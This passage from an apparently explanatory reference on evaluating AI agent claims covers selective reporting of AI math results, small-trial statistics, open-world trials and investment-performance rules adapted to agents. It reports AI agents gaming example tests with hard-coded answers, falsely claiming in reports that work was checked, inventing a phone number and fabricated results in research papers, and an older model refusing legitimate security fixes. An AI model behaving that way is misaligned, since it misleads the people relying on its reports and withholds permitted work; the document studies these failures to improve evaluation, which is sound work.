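The last row is a minimum, because OpenAI was still adding Lean proofs and a result without one may still be correct. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, which changes the rates by less than a tenth of a point.

Solving even 4% of 4,000 research problems is extraordinary, but it is far below the 45% that Leech and colleagues cite from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The drop doesn't mean the model got worse, because a lab that starts with promising problems and then moves to a much longer list should expect its success rate to fall. This is why AGMAI wanted to know how labs choose problems as well as how many they try.

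A single total also hides differences in difficulty. Leech and colleagues count 90 results on a list of 500 top open problems ranked by AI models. If OpenAI's model tried all 500, it made progress on 18% of them and on only about 8% of the remaining 3,500. If it tried fewer than 500, its rate on the top problems was higher. So the famous problems weren't necessarily the hardest for it, perhaps because people have written more about them.

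The missing failures also affect estimates of the computing power used. OpenAI said the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If that average covers only the published results, and each failed problem used as much, the total is about 32 hours per published result and 51 per full solution. At least one result took more computing power than usual. OpenAI said its proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, didn't come from the standard procedure.

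Outsiders can't check the success rate by rerunning the problems, because OpenAI hasn't released the model. AGMAI had asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI declined. Readers can inspect the proofs but can't verify the figure of 4,000.

### Lists that outsiders chose

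It's safer to start from a list the lab had no part in choosing. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. In November, for example, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis working with internal Claude models.

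Unlike OpenAI's 9.3%, the 32% figure counts every problem that anyone resolved, with any model and after any number of attempts. It therefore measures how much of well-known mathematics has been settled, not how often an agent succeeds. No single model can have solved more than 32 of those problems in that period, and most will have solved far fewer. But since the ranking doesn't depend on what companies chose to announce, the result is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies have only been solving problems nobody cared about.

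It also helps address the suspicion that many AI results are counterexamples, which would make them less impressive because finding one counterexample can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human ones over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 21%, for OpenAI's release.

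A list of unsolved problems can change while people are working on it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a benchmark of open problems that mathematicians helped grade by importance. Epoch AI expanded it to 50 problems in July 2026, removed two others, and recorded both changes publicly. Without that record, readers couldn't tell whether someone had dropped the problems AI kept failing. Epoch AI also declined to count one solution as AI's because the solution's authors couldn't separate the model's ideas from their own.

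First Proof tests AI models on sets of ten problems that mathematicians have solved but haven't published solutions to. OpenAI said that its model might have solved five of the first ten. The Stack reports that OpenAI's researchers had prompted the model as it worked, although the rules forbid human help, and hadn't kept clear records. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven right on the second set, in June. Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since a 95% interval for six out of ten runs from 26% to 88%. People had also already solved these problems, so the rate should be higher than on open problems.

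### Putting limits on an unknown rate

When a judge has a full list of cases but doesn't know every outcome, the success rate must lie between what it would be if every unknown case were a failure and what it would be if every one were a success.

Suppose 40 companies announced agent pilots. A year later, 12 report success, 8 report failure and 20 say nothing. Among the 20 that reported a result, 60% succeeded. Among all 40, the rate could be anything from 30% (12/40) to 80% (32/40). That range is too wide to be much use, but a few phone calls can narrow it. If the judge contacts ten of the silent companies at random and finds that two succeeded, the limits become 35% and 60%. The best single estimate is 40%, since about four of the 20 silent pilots probably succeeded. The selection has to be random because the companies that are easiest to reach may be the ones pleased with their pilots.

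Sometimes there is no list, only a number of successes. The judge can then work out how many hidden failures it would take to bring the success rate down to some level. With s successes, the rate falls to p when there are

s × (1 − p)/p

failures. OpenAI's ten results from August would represent a 50% success rate if there were 10 failures, 10% if there were 90, and 2% if there were 490.

Whether that many failures is plausible depends mostly on cost. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 for each result in the October release. If the August attempts cost about the same, 490 failures would have cost between $49,000 and $490,000, which OpenAI could easily afford. So the ten successes are consistent with the rumoured 2% success rate. For a robot trial in which each failure wrecks a $50,000 machine, the same calculation would rule out hundreds of hidden failures.

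The number of available problems can also limit how many failures went unreported. Bloom's database listed 685 open problems at the end of October 2025. If a lab had announced 20 new solutions from it that day, it would have solved at least 2.9% of the problems it tried (20/685), because it couldn't have tried more than 685. Its success rate per attempt could have been much lower if it ran its model 50 times on each problem, and someone who can run the model only once per problem needs to know that rate.

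## Testing the claim on fresh tasks

Discounting results that someone else chose is a fallback. Anyone who can run the agent can instead test it on tasks its developer has never seen. Thirty tasks are enough to tell an agent that usually works from one that rarely does, provided the tester decides in advance what will count as success.

### Designing a small trial

Suppose a software company wants to know whether a coding agent can fix the bugs its customers report. It first writes down which bugs it means, for example every report from the past three months that an engineer closed within a day. The result will apply only to bugs like those. The company then numbers the reports and uses a random-number generator to pick 30, because an engineer would tend to choose bugs that seemed suited to an agent.

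Any further filter on the tasks narrows the claim that the results can support. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, each known to have taken people between 20 minutes and four hours. It included only issues for which the original programmer had written tests, and started with the shortest. The tests made automatic grading possible, but these filters make the results a weaker guide to long issues, or to work that nobody writes tests for.

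The company also sets the number of attempts, the budget and the scoring rule before the first run. A rule such as "a reviewer would accept the fix without changes" is less open to dispute than "the fix is good". Crashes, timeouts, refusals and runs that deliver nothing all count as failures. If the company wants to excuse failures of its own equipment, it should write that exception down beforehand.

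Next it freezes the variant. This is hard with a hosted model because the provider controls which model answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, including its coding tool Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Claude Code noted the switch only in a separate log entry. Developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal. A buyer who plans to use Claude Code should count the Opus 4.8 answers, since customers get them too, but someone measuring Fable 5 itself should exclude them.

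The graders shouldn't know who wrote each fix. The company can mix the agent's fixes with its engineers' fixes for similar bugs, remove the names, and give them all to reviewers who had no part in the trial. The engineers' rejection rate then provides a baseline. If the reviewers reject 20% of the engineers' fixes, an agent with 25% rejected is doing well. Reviewers may still recognise an agent's style, so the company should also ask them to guess who wrote each fix and report how often they were right.

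The final report covers every attempt, including those the company would rather forget.

### How many successes are enough

An agent with failure rate f completes n independent tasks without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record still allows at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect.

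| Straight successes | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Above about 30 tasks, 3/n is close enough.

An agent that fails one task in eight still has about a 7% chance of succeeding at 20 in a row, so such a streak doesn't prove that an agent is reliable. Requiring a perfect record also rejects good agents. An agent that fails only 2% of tasks has a 30% chance of completing 59 without a failure. The tester can reach the same conclusion by running 93 tasks and allowing one failure, or by running 124 and allowing two. With the 124-task plan, that agent's chance of passing rises to 55%. The tester has to choose among these plans before starting.

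Many buyers only need to know whether an agent succeeds 40% or 80% of the time. If the agent succeeds on about half the tasks, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 18 percentage points with 30 tasks, 10 with 100, and 5 with 400.

To compare two agents, the tester should give both the same tasks and look at those where one succeeded and the other failed. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favor either one. If there are six such tasks and all favor the same agent, the two-sided p-value is 3%. With five, it is 6%. Two similar agents may differ on fewer than six of 30 tasks, and then the trial can't show which is better.

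A record without failures also means little unless the tester looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when researchers report no harms from a drug, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. An agent that sends the right refund but emails the receipt to a stranger has a perfect record if the tester checks only the refund.

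### More tasks or more attempts at each

The formulas above assume that each attempt is at a different task. Repeated attempts at one task tend to share a result, so they add less information. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, ran 17 models three times on each task in a coding benchmark. Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like a report from a security tester. Its successor, Fable 5.1, fixed everything in the same report. The older model apparently treated a request to fix security weaknesses as dangerous, so its three failures probably had one cause and are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

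If a tester makes k attempts at each task, and results on the same task have correlation ρ, the standard error of the success rate is larger than for independent attempts by a factor of

√(1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

The agent in the earlier example always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on a third, and has even odds on the rest, so the correlation between its attempts at the same task is 2/3. One attempt at each of 100 tasks gives 100 independent attempts, but 100 attempts spread evenly over 20 tasks are worth only about 27 independent ones. More attempts at those 20 tasks can never raise that total above 30.

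Repeating tasks makes more sense when they are expensive to prepare. METR had to build and test a separate software environment for each of its issues. If preparing a task costs ten times as much as an attempt, and the correlation is 2/3, two attempts per task give the most precise estimate for a given budget.

Repeated runs are the only way to measure consistency. Scale AI, which makes tests and training data for AI models, reports in *SWE Atlas is Complete* that coding models were two to three times as likely to solve a task in at least one of three tries as in all three. A company short of money could run every task once, then pick ten at random and run each of those twice more.

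### How stopping early misleads

Devin succeeded at the first two tasks Answer.AI gave it, but at only one of the next 18. A team that let itself stop while results were good would have stopped after the first two.

Suppose testers plan ten attempts but stop and report 100% if the first two succeed. If the agent succeeds half the time, they stop early a quarter of the time, and the success rate they report averages 60% instead of 50%, even though they never hide a failure. A judge who starts from a uniform prior is misled less, because two successes in two attempts raise the estimate only to 75%, but most people just read the reported percentage.

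Restarting the test after a failure does more damage. If an agent fails on its 30th task, its developer may blame a small bug, fix it, and ask to begin again. An agent with a 5% failure rate has a 5% chance of completing 59 tasks in a row. If it gets ten tries and the fixes make no real difference, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 39%. Even if a fix is real, the developer now has a new variant, which needs new tasks and a count that includes the earlier trials.

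Testers can stop early if they wrote the stopping rule in advance. A tester who requires 59 straight successes can stop at the first failure because the agent has already failed the trial.

### Agents that passed only the examples

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high score can mean little when the developer has seen the test. The developers in the experiment were coding agents. Each got written requirements for a new agent, such as one that translates scientific papers or answers questions from a company database, along with two example cases. It could submit its work up to ten times over eight hours, and each time it received a score and comments on the two examples. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six cases its developer had never seen.

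Five models each attempted ten such projects, producing 50 agents. At the end of development, eleven of the agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples. Those eleven averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

Since the eleven stand out because of their high scores, luck would account for some of the fall, but it can't account for 80 points. More tellingly, all 50 agents averaged 11.2 on the unseen cases, so the ones with nearly perfect scores on the examples did no better than the rest.

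The database agent built by the model Qwen3.6 scored as high as 99 on the examples and finished at 96. It was a 2,073-line script that searched each request for phrases from the two examples and ran database queries written specially for them. It never used the language model it was supposed to be built around, and it failed all six unseen requests, five of them within a hundredth of a second.

Overfitting to the examples doesn't explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues designed the unseen cases to test parts of the requirements that the examples left out. The customer asked for those parts too, so testing them is fair, but an agent could fail them simply because its builder did incomplete work. Five other projects, in which builders had to improve an existing agent, offer a cleaner comparison because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained an average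 of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Some of that difference is the winner's curse, since the experiment kept each builder's highest-scoring version, and in 19 of 25 runs that version beat the next best by at most one solved case.

The experiment also supports some of the precautions above:

- Repeat the whole process if the claim is about the builder. When GPT-5.6 Sol carried out one project three times under the same conditions, the results scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5.
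- Test the old system alongside the new one. On one benchmark of office work, the same unmodified agent scored anywhere from 21 to 68 in five measurements on 40 tasks. Chance alone should move such a score by about 8 points at most, so something in the test itself probably changed between measurements.
- Run the agent instead of reading its code. Leaving out Qwen3.6, whose code was the worst, agents that scored zero on the unseen cases got 44.2 points in a code review, and the others got 45.8.
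- Don't rely on the agent's own report. In 9 of 61 final reports, the builder claimed to have finished or checked something when the records showed otherwise. None of the 21 reports that admitted problems had this fault.

The AI model that graded the new agents came from the same family as some of the builders, so small differences between builders mean little. Developers have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher. Neither point justifies relying on the example scores, because the same kind of model graded both sets of cases.

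### Tasks too costly to repeat

Some tasks take a week, cost thousands of dollars or involve outsiders who wouldn't want to deal with 59 attempts. Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations" for these tasks. Researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks in a real setting, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, and judge it mainly by reading its logs. The team runs a series of these trials called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which began with the App Store trial.

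Other tests had already shown that agents could program, so the team asked for a simple app and focused on the paperwork of publishing it. The trial would succeed if the app appeared in the store, and the team would also count how often the agent needed avoidable help. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had its own virtual Mac and accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer service.

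The team did two dry runs, stopping each before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and fixed the faults they found. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50. By the standard for company demonstrations, the dry runs were rehearsals, so the record is one success in one full attempt after two partial ones. Readers can take the dry runs into account because the team reported them.

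In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, complete Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The whole trial cost about $1,000. People stepped in five times, and only the intervention over lost login details was avoidable. After asking for help, the agent found an access key where the team had stored it.

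The agent had been willing to ask about its login, but when Apple's form required a phone number, it entered one reserved for fiction. The team discovered this only in the logs. They had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they think this may have encouraged it to make up a number. Scoring rules can therefore change an agent's behavior as well as its score.

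Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for trials like this:

1. State which ability the trial measures and what a success would show.
2. Allow help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how people gave it.
3. Analyse the logs and publish them, so that outsiders can check the conclusions.
4. Have an automatic monitor watch the agent as it works. One might have caught the phone number before Apple received it.
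5. Do dry runs first.
6. Report the cost, so that readers can judge whether a larger budget would have achieved more.

They acknowledge the limits of a single run. It doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, and it can't be used to rank agents, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. Nobody can repeat it exactly, since websites change and later agents may find accounts of the first trial online. Logs can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers may miss things. Apple raised no serious objections in this case, so the trial didn't show how the agent would respond to a rejection.

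### Research questions nobody had published

The same group then tried a harder kind of task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They asked an agent to answer the main questions from two research papers that were not yet public. One paper was about controlling a language model's personality, and the other was about detecting when a prediction model has become unreliable. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

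They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agent had reviewed the literature well, run hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the technical problems by itself. But it gave up its more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and answered criticism by adding caveats. It left more than half of its model budget unspent both times.

Before the experiments, twelve collaborators recorded their predictions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. Ten of the twelve correctly predicted that the agent would take shortcuts. However, of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors, nine expected the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, and it didn't. Without these records, people could easily have claimed afterwards that everyone knew agents were good at engineering and bad at judgment.

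The grading wasn't blind, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also already answered the same questions in their own way. One member of the core team had co-written one of the original papers, and several members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team disclosed all this and released the reviews, the survey and the logs, except the detailed logs for the still-unpublished paper. Some evidence doesn't depend on the graders' opinions. Both papers were over the conference's page limit, and the agent's own reviewing assistant never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds.

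People also intervened three times, by fixing a fault in OpenClaw, extending the deadline by a day, and asking for a more readable version. If anything, the last two would have helped the agent.

A common objection was that the agent might have done better with a better scaffold. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, includes criticism that the system had too few guardrails and that a stricter scaffold would solve some of its problems. Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and found most of the same weaknesses. That agent also managed its resources badly, but in the opposite way, spending its whole budget in just over two days. One repeat with another model makes the scaffold a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

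Two later tests on unseen research problems support the same conclusion. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement. For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) used unpublished ideas from scientists at US national laboratories, who also listed what a good follow-up paper would have to contain. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all of the scientists' requirements.

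Welleck also found that 114 of the papers failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues found no such problem in their final papers. Their main agent was told to check its assistants' work and caught five false or invented results, which may explain much of the difference.

Unpublished questions work only for a while. The paper on language-model personalities is now public, so a newer model might have read the answer.

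### How a trial goes wrong

Common signs of a faulty grader are a task that every agent fails and work that looks right but gets no credit. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter compared the instructions, the agents' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Experienced programmers and human-supervised AI agents then examined those tasks. Before a small trial, the tester can do a simpler check by running a known good solution and an empty one through the grader, which should pass the first and fail the second.

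If tasks or answers have leaked online, an agent will tend to do much better on public tasks than on private ones, and its log may show it looking up the solution. In early results from Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the tasks based on public code and 14.9% of those based on private companies' code, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. The private tasks may have been harder, so a gap like this doesn't prove there was a leak, but it is a reason to read the logs. A company that tests an agent on old bugs should also make sure the agent can't reach the fixed version of the code.

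Help from staff is harder to spot because each instance seems too small to mention. If an agent asks which of two files is causing a bug and an engineer tells it, the engineer may have done the hardest part of the task. The signs are messages in the log that no customer would have sent, and success rates that depend on who was supervising. It helps to list the permitted kinds of assistance beforehand and report the success rate with and without the runs where staff gave any other kind.

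Testers can also badly underestimate an agent if they put too little effort into getting it to perform. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model on a test of working out the rules of unfamiliar games. The model scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard scaffold, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with a scaffold that preserved its reasoning between requests, at a cost of $19,000.

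Crashes, tool errors and large unspent budgets are signs of this problem. The remedy is to set aside some practice tasks, let the developer adjust the setup on those, and freeze the setup before drawing the real tasks. If the developer adjusts the agent on the trial's own tasks, those tasks are no longer fresh, and the score will need a discount again.

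## What investment performance standards require, and the same rules for agents

Most people who read an announcement about an agent will never test it themselves, so they depend on what the developer decides to report. Clients choosing an investment manager are in a similar position, and finance has two well-developed sets of rules about what a manager should show them. The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) are a voluntary code that covers a firm's whole record. The Marketing Rule, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is legally binding and covers investment advisers' advertisements.

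### The star account

An investment manager may run one strategy for dozens of clients in separate accounts. The results differ because clients join at different times, hold different amounts of cash, or forbid certain shares. Without rules, the manager could mislead new clients with accurate figures by presenting the best-performing account as typical, leaving out clients who had quit, and starting the chart in the year that made the line look steepest.

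Detamore-Rodman writes that there were no standards for presenting investment results until the late 1980s. In 1987 the misuse of performance figures led the SEC to consider intervening, and an industry body, the Financial Analysts Federation, wrote its own guidelines before the SEC could act. One of its successors, CFA Institute, a global association of investment professionals, sponsored the first edition of GIPS in 1999. The current edition, CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019), took effect in January 2020.

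### What GIPS requires

The central rule is that a firm must put every actual, fee-paying, discretionary account into at least one composite, the combined record of all portfolios run to the same strategy. "Discretionary" means that the client leaves the manager free to carry out the strategy. The composite's return is an average weighted by account size. Suppose a firm's six accounts, each holding $10 million, return 31%, 12%, 9%, 6%, 4% and −2%. The composite's return is 10%, so a new client sees that figure instead of 31%. If the account that lost money had held $50 million, the composite's return would be 5.2%.

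A firm can't improve a composite's past returns by changing which accounts belong to it. A new definition of a composite applies only from then on, and when an account moves to another composite, its past results stay in the old one. Closed accounts also stay in the history, up to the last full period for which the firm managed them. This prevents the survivorship bias that comes from averaging only the survivors' returns. The rule still leaves a small gap. If the firm measures returns monthly and a client leaves on the 20th after heavy losses, the composite omits those 20 days.

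The firm must show at least five years of annual results, or the composite's whole life if that is shorter, and add another year annually until it shows ten. It must show each year's return next to that of a suitable benchmark. For a composite with six or more accounts over the full year, the firm must also report how much their returns varied. In the example, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points, as large as the average return, so a new client would know that many accounts' returns were far from 10%.

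GIPS forbids joining simulated results to real ones. Otherwise, a firm could take a strategy it launched last year, attach nine years of backtest, and present a ten-year record. Managers who move to a new firm can bring their old record only if nearly all the people who made the decisions moved too, their way of making decisions is substantially intact, the new firm has the supporting documents, and the record has no break.

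The standards also apply to the whole firm, so it can't follow them only for its best strategy. Nor can it say it complies "except for" some rule. It must keep a list of all its composites, including any discontinued in the past five years, and give prospective clients the report on any of them on request. If it finds a material error in a report, it must send the corrected version to current clients who received the wrong one and try to get it to prospective clients who did. CFA Institute says these duties to include every account and disclose every strategy "prevent firms from cherry-picking their best performance".

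GIPS recommends, but doesn't require, that a firm pay an outside verifier to check its compliance. The verifier tests whether the firm has designed suitable policies and follows them throughout the business. A verified firm's report must include the sentence "Verification does not provide assurance on the accuracy of any specific performance report." Clients who want more assurance can ask whether the firm has also paid for a performance examination, which tests one composite.

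### What the Marketing Rule requires

The SEC adopted its current rule in December 2020, and advisers had to follow it from November 2022. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021) gives the full text. The rule bans misleading advertisements, including any that select results or time periods in a way that isn't "fair and balanced", and sets specific conditions for performance figures.

An adviser that advertises gross returns, before fees, must show net returns at least as prominently and calculate them over the same period by the same method. GIPS only recommends showing both. Over ten years, $100,000 growing at 8% a year becomes about $216,000, but a 1.5-point annual fee reduces the growth rate to 6.5% and the total to about $188,000.

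An adviser who advertises returns must show them for one, five and ten years, with equal prominence, and each period must end no earlier than the last calendar year-end. If the portfolio hasn't existed for one of those periods, the adviser must show returns for its whole life instead. An adviser therefore can't advertise only the three years that included a boom. Private funds are exempt from this requirement.

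An adviser that shows the results of only a few investments from a portfolio, which the SEC calls extracted performance, must also provide the whole portfolio's results or offer to send them promptly. An adviser that shows one portfolio as an example of a strategy must include all similar portfolios, unless leaving some out doesn't make the results materially better. This exception makes the rule looser than the GIPS rule on composites, but both have the same purpose.

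Hypothetical performance means results that no portfolio of the adviser actually achieved, such as backtests, model portfolios and targets. An adviser can advertise such results only if it has procedures to ensure they are relevant to the intended audience's finances and goals. It must also explain the assumptions, risks and limitations well enough for that audience to understand them. Labeling the results "hypothetical" is not enough; in a 2000 case, the SEC took the view that the word didn't fully convey the limits of backtested returns. In a 1996 case, it objected to a backtest partly because the trading program had changed during the period the results covered, much as a developer might change an agent's scaffold halfway through a benchmark.

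Advisers must keep the documents needed to show how they calculated an advertised return. The rule doesn't cover unscripted live speech, which is subject only to the general law against fraud.

### Staff guidance in 2025 and 2026

SEC staff have since relaxed some of these conditions in their answers to common questions. The answers have no legal force, but an adviser who follows them can expect the staff not to recommend enforcement action.

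In March 2025, the SEC's *Marketing Compliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) allowed advisers to show the gross return of an extract without its net return, on four conditions. The adviser must label the figure as gross and also show the whole portfolio's gross and net returns. Those returns must be at least as prominent as the extract's and easy to compare with it, and they must cover a period that includes the extract's full period. SEC staff apply similar conditions to measures such as the Sharpe ratio. This seems reasonable, because a reader who can see the full record is unlikely to mistake one good investment for the whole portfolio.

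The January 2026 guidance is easier to abuse. Katten's *Marketing Rule Relief for Investment Advisers* explains that an adviser may now calculate net returns from the fees past clients actually paid, even if new clients will pay more, as long as the adviser illustrates and adequately discloses the difference. Suppose a strategy earned 8% before fees, its first clients paid 0.5%, and new clients will pay 1.5%. The adviser can advertise 7.5%, although a new client would have kept 6.5%. A reader who misses the disclosure will expect too much.

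Stockbrokers may now publish projected returns too, under conditions close to the Marketing Rule's. Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns* reports that in October 2026 the SEC approved the rule change by FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, which had generally banned such projections. State securities regulators had said they couldn't support the change without stronger protection for ordinary investors. FINRA says the exception is generally for investors with the expertise to evaluate a projection, not for mass advertising.

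### A return of 2,700 percent

The first case under the amended Marketing Rule shows why hypothetical returns need these conditions. In August 2023, the SEC (2023) charged Titan, an adviser that sells complex strategies to the public through a phone app, with advertising "annualized" returns of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. Mayer Brown's *5 Takeaways from SEC's First Marketing Rule Action* (2023) explains that Titan had calculated a hypothetical return of 21% for the three weeks from 10 to 31 August 2021 and assumed the strategy would earn the same in every three-week period for a year.

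A year contains about 17.4 such periods, and 1.21 to the power of 17.4 is about 27.6, a gain of roughly 2,650%. A return slightly above 21% gives the advertised figure. The method magnifies whatever happened in the first few weeks. If the return had been 5%, the same calculation would have produced 134%.

The advertisements didn't tell readers about the three weeks or the assumption, or whether the figure allowed for fees. Titan settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid an $850,000 penalty and returned about $192,000 in gains and interest. GIPS would have ruled out the figure on simpler grounds, because it forbids annualizing returns for periods shorter than a year.

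Later cases were often about missing procedures rather than absurd numbers. The following month, the SEC (2023) announced settlements totaling $850,000 with nine advisers that had published hypothetical returns on their websites without the required policies. Sidley's *2025 Fiscal Year in Review* (2025) describes a December 2024 settlement in which an adviser paid $175,000, partly for the same fault and partly for lacking adequate records of how it had calculated its advertised performance. Inadequate records are easier for the SEC to prove than a false return, because the adviser has to be able to support the return it advertised and the SEC doesn't have to find the true one.

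### Do the standards make records more accurate?

Including closed accounts in the average removes a known error by arithmetic, but research on which firms comply with GIPS doesn't show whether firms that claim compliance report more accurate returns. Foster, Pyles and Ngo (2021), in *GIPS and Hedge Funds*, matched a sample of hedge funds with the list of compliant firms. Compliant funds were typically smaller, had less experienced managers and charged lower performance fees, and their past returns weren't significantly different from those of other funds. Foster and colleagues conclude that compliance works as a certificate for managers who need to earn trust.

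The similar returns could mean the standards change little. They could also mean that compliant managers were slightly better and reported more honestly, so the two effects cancelled out. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing reported returns with complete account records.

The largest weakness of GIPS is that compliance is voluntary. *Global Investment Performance Standards* (Shashoua, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 organizations claim compliance, including the 25 largest asset managers, but most managers of alternative investments such as private equity do not. Sean Gilligan, a compliance adviser who sits on a GIPS committee, told Shashoua that these managers won't comply unless someone requires it, and that their clients don't want to restrict which managers they can hire.

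In CFA Institute's *2024 Asset Owner Survey* (2025), 68% of pension funds and other asset owners said they require or ask about GIPS compliance when choosing managers for assets that are easy to sell, but only 41% do for assets that are hard to sell. The true shares may be lower, because 31% of respondents claimed compliance themselves and probably care about it more than most. Still, the pattern suggests that a voluntary standard depends on buyers who ask for it.

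A firm that complies can still make its results look better than they are. It defines its own composites and, according to CFA Institute's *Overview of the Global Investment Performance Standards*, writes its own definition of discretion, which it must apply consistently. A firm that treats mildly restricted accounts as non-discretionary can keep them out of every composite. Firms can also set a minimum account size, and about half do, according to RegTech Analyst's *GIPS compliance in 2025*. An account that loses enough money to fall below the minimum leaves the composite, although its earlier losses stay in the record.

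Firms can choose whether to include accounts that pay no fee. A firm that tests a strategy with its own money can therefore leave out the test if it goes badly, as fund companies do with incubated funds.

GIPS also doesn't stop a firm from promoting its best composite. If a firm runs 30 equally good strategies, the luckiest will do about two standard deviations better than the average. But a client can see from the firm's list of composites how many there are, and can ask for the report on each one. The client needs that count to work out how much to discount the best result for luck.

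### The rules translated

The rules for agents below are this reference's own proposal, adapted from the investment standards. They apply to claims that an agent usually succeeds at some kind of work, not to claims that it can do something at all.

| Rule in finance | Proposed rule for agents |
|---|---|
| Put every qualifying portfolio in a composite | Declare a class of tasks in advance and count every attempt at a task in it |
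| Keep closed portfolios in the record | Keep crashed, cancelled and restarted attempts in the record |
| Don't redefine a composite retroactively | Apply changes to the task class only to later attempts |
| Show five years of results, building to ten | Show at least 100 different tasks, all attempted by one version |
| Show the spread among portfolios | Show results for each customer or type of task |
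| Show net returns as prominently as gross | Show successes without human help as prominently as all successes, and give the full cost |
| Show one, five and ten years | For an agent in use, show the latest full month and the version's whole life |
| Don't annualize less than a year | Don't turn one fast run into a rate per day or year |
| Show the whole portfolio with an extract | Show the success rate for the whole task class with any clip |
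| Explain simulated returns and don't join them to real ones | Report sandbox scores separately and say how the sandbox differs from customers' work |
| Carry over a record only if the people and process do | Don't credit a new version with an old version's results |
| Comply as a whole firm | Follow the rules for every agent on sale and list discontinued task classes |
| Say what verification covers | Say what an outside checker examined and what it didn't |

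A task class needs a description that lets a stranger decide, without running the agent, whether a new task belongs. "Bug reports that an engineer closed within a day" meets this requirement, but "bugs suited to automation" doesn't. The class should also be as broad as the claim it supports, so results for fixing spelling mistakes in error messages can't support an advertisement that the agent fixes bugs.

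Developers should exclude some tasks, as investment firms exclude non-discretionary accounts. An agent can't repair a program if the customer never gave it access, and some requests turn out to be impossible. The developer should write down its reasons for excluding tasks before testing and report how many it excluded for each. If it excludes 30 of 100 tasks and the agent completes 56 of the remaining 70, the reported success rate is 80%, but the agent completed only 56% of what customers asked for.

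GIPS lets firms choose whether to include accounts that pay no fee. That rule needs changing for agents, because copying it directly would let developers leave out their internal tests, the attempts they are most likely to hide. So under the proposal, every attempt at a declared class counts once the developer has announced the class, whoever pays. Work done before the announcement doesn't count toward the success rate, but the developer should state how many variants it tried and on which tasks.

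The agent's equivalent of a fee is everything a customer must add to get the result. Suppose an agent closes 80 of 100 support requests, but employees had to step in on 25 of those 80. Its gross success rate is 80% and its net rate is 55%. Both are useful, because a company will get something like the gross rate if it supervises the agent and something like the net rate if it doesn't. The cost should include failed attempts, setup and the time people spent helping and checking. In light of the January 2026 guidance on fees, a developer whose own engineers supervised the trial, or who paid nothing for computing, should calculate the cost at the prices a customer would pay.

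Results for each customer show how much an agent's success rate varies between companies, which the overall average does not. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time at every company is a safer purchase than one that averages 60% by succeeding 95% of the time at some companies and 25% at others, unless the buyer knows which group its own company belongs to.

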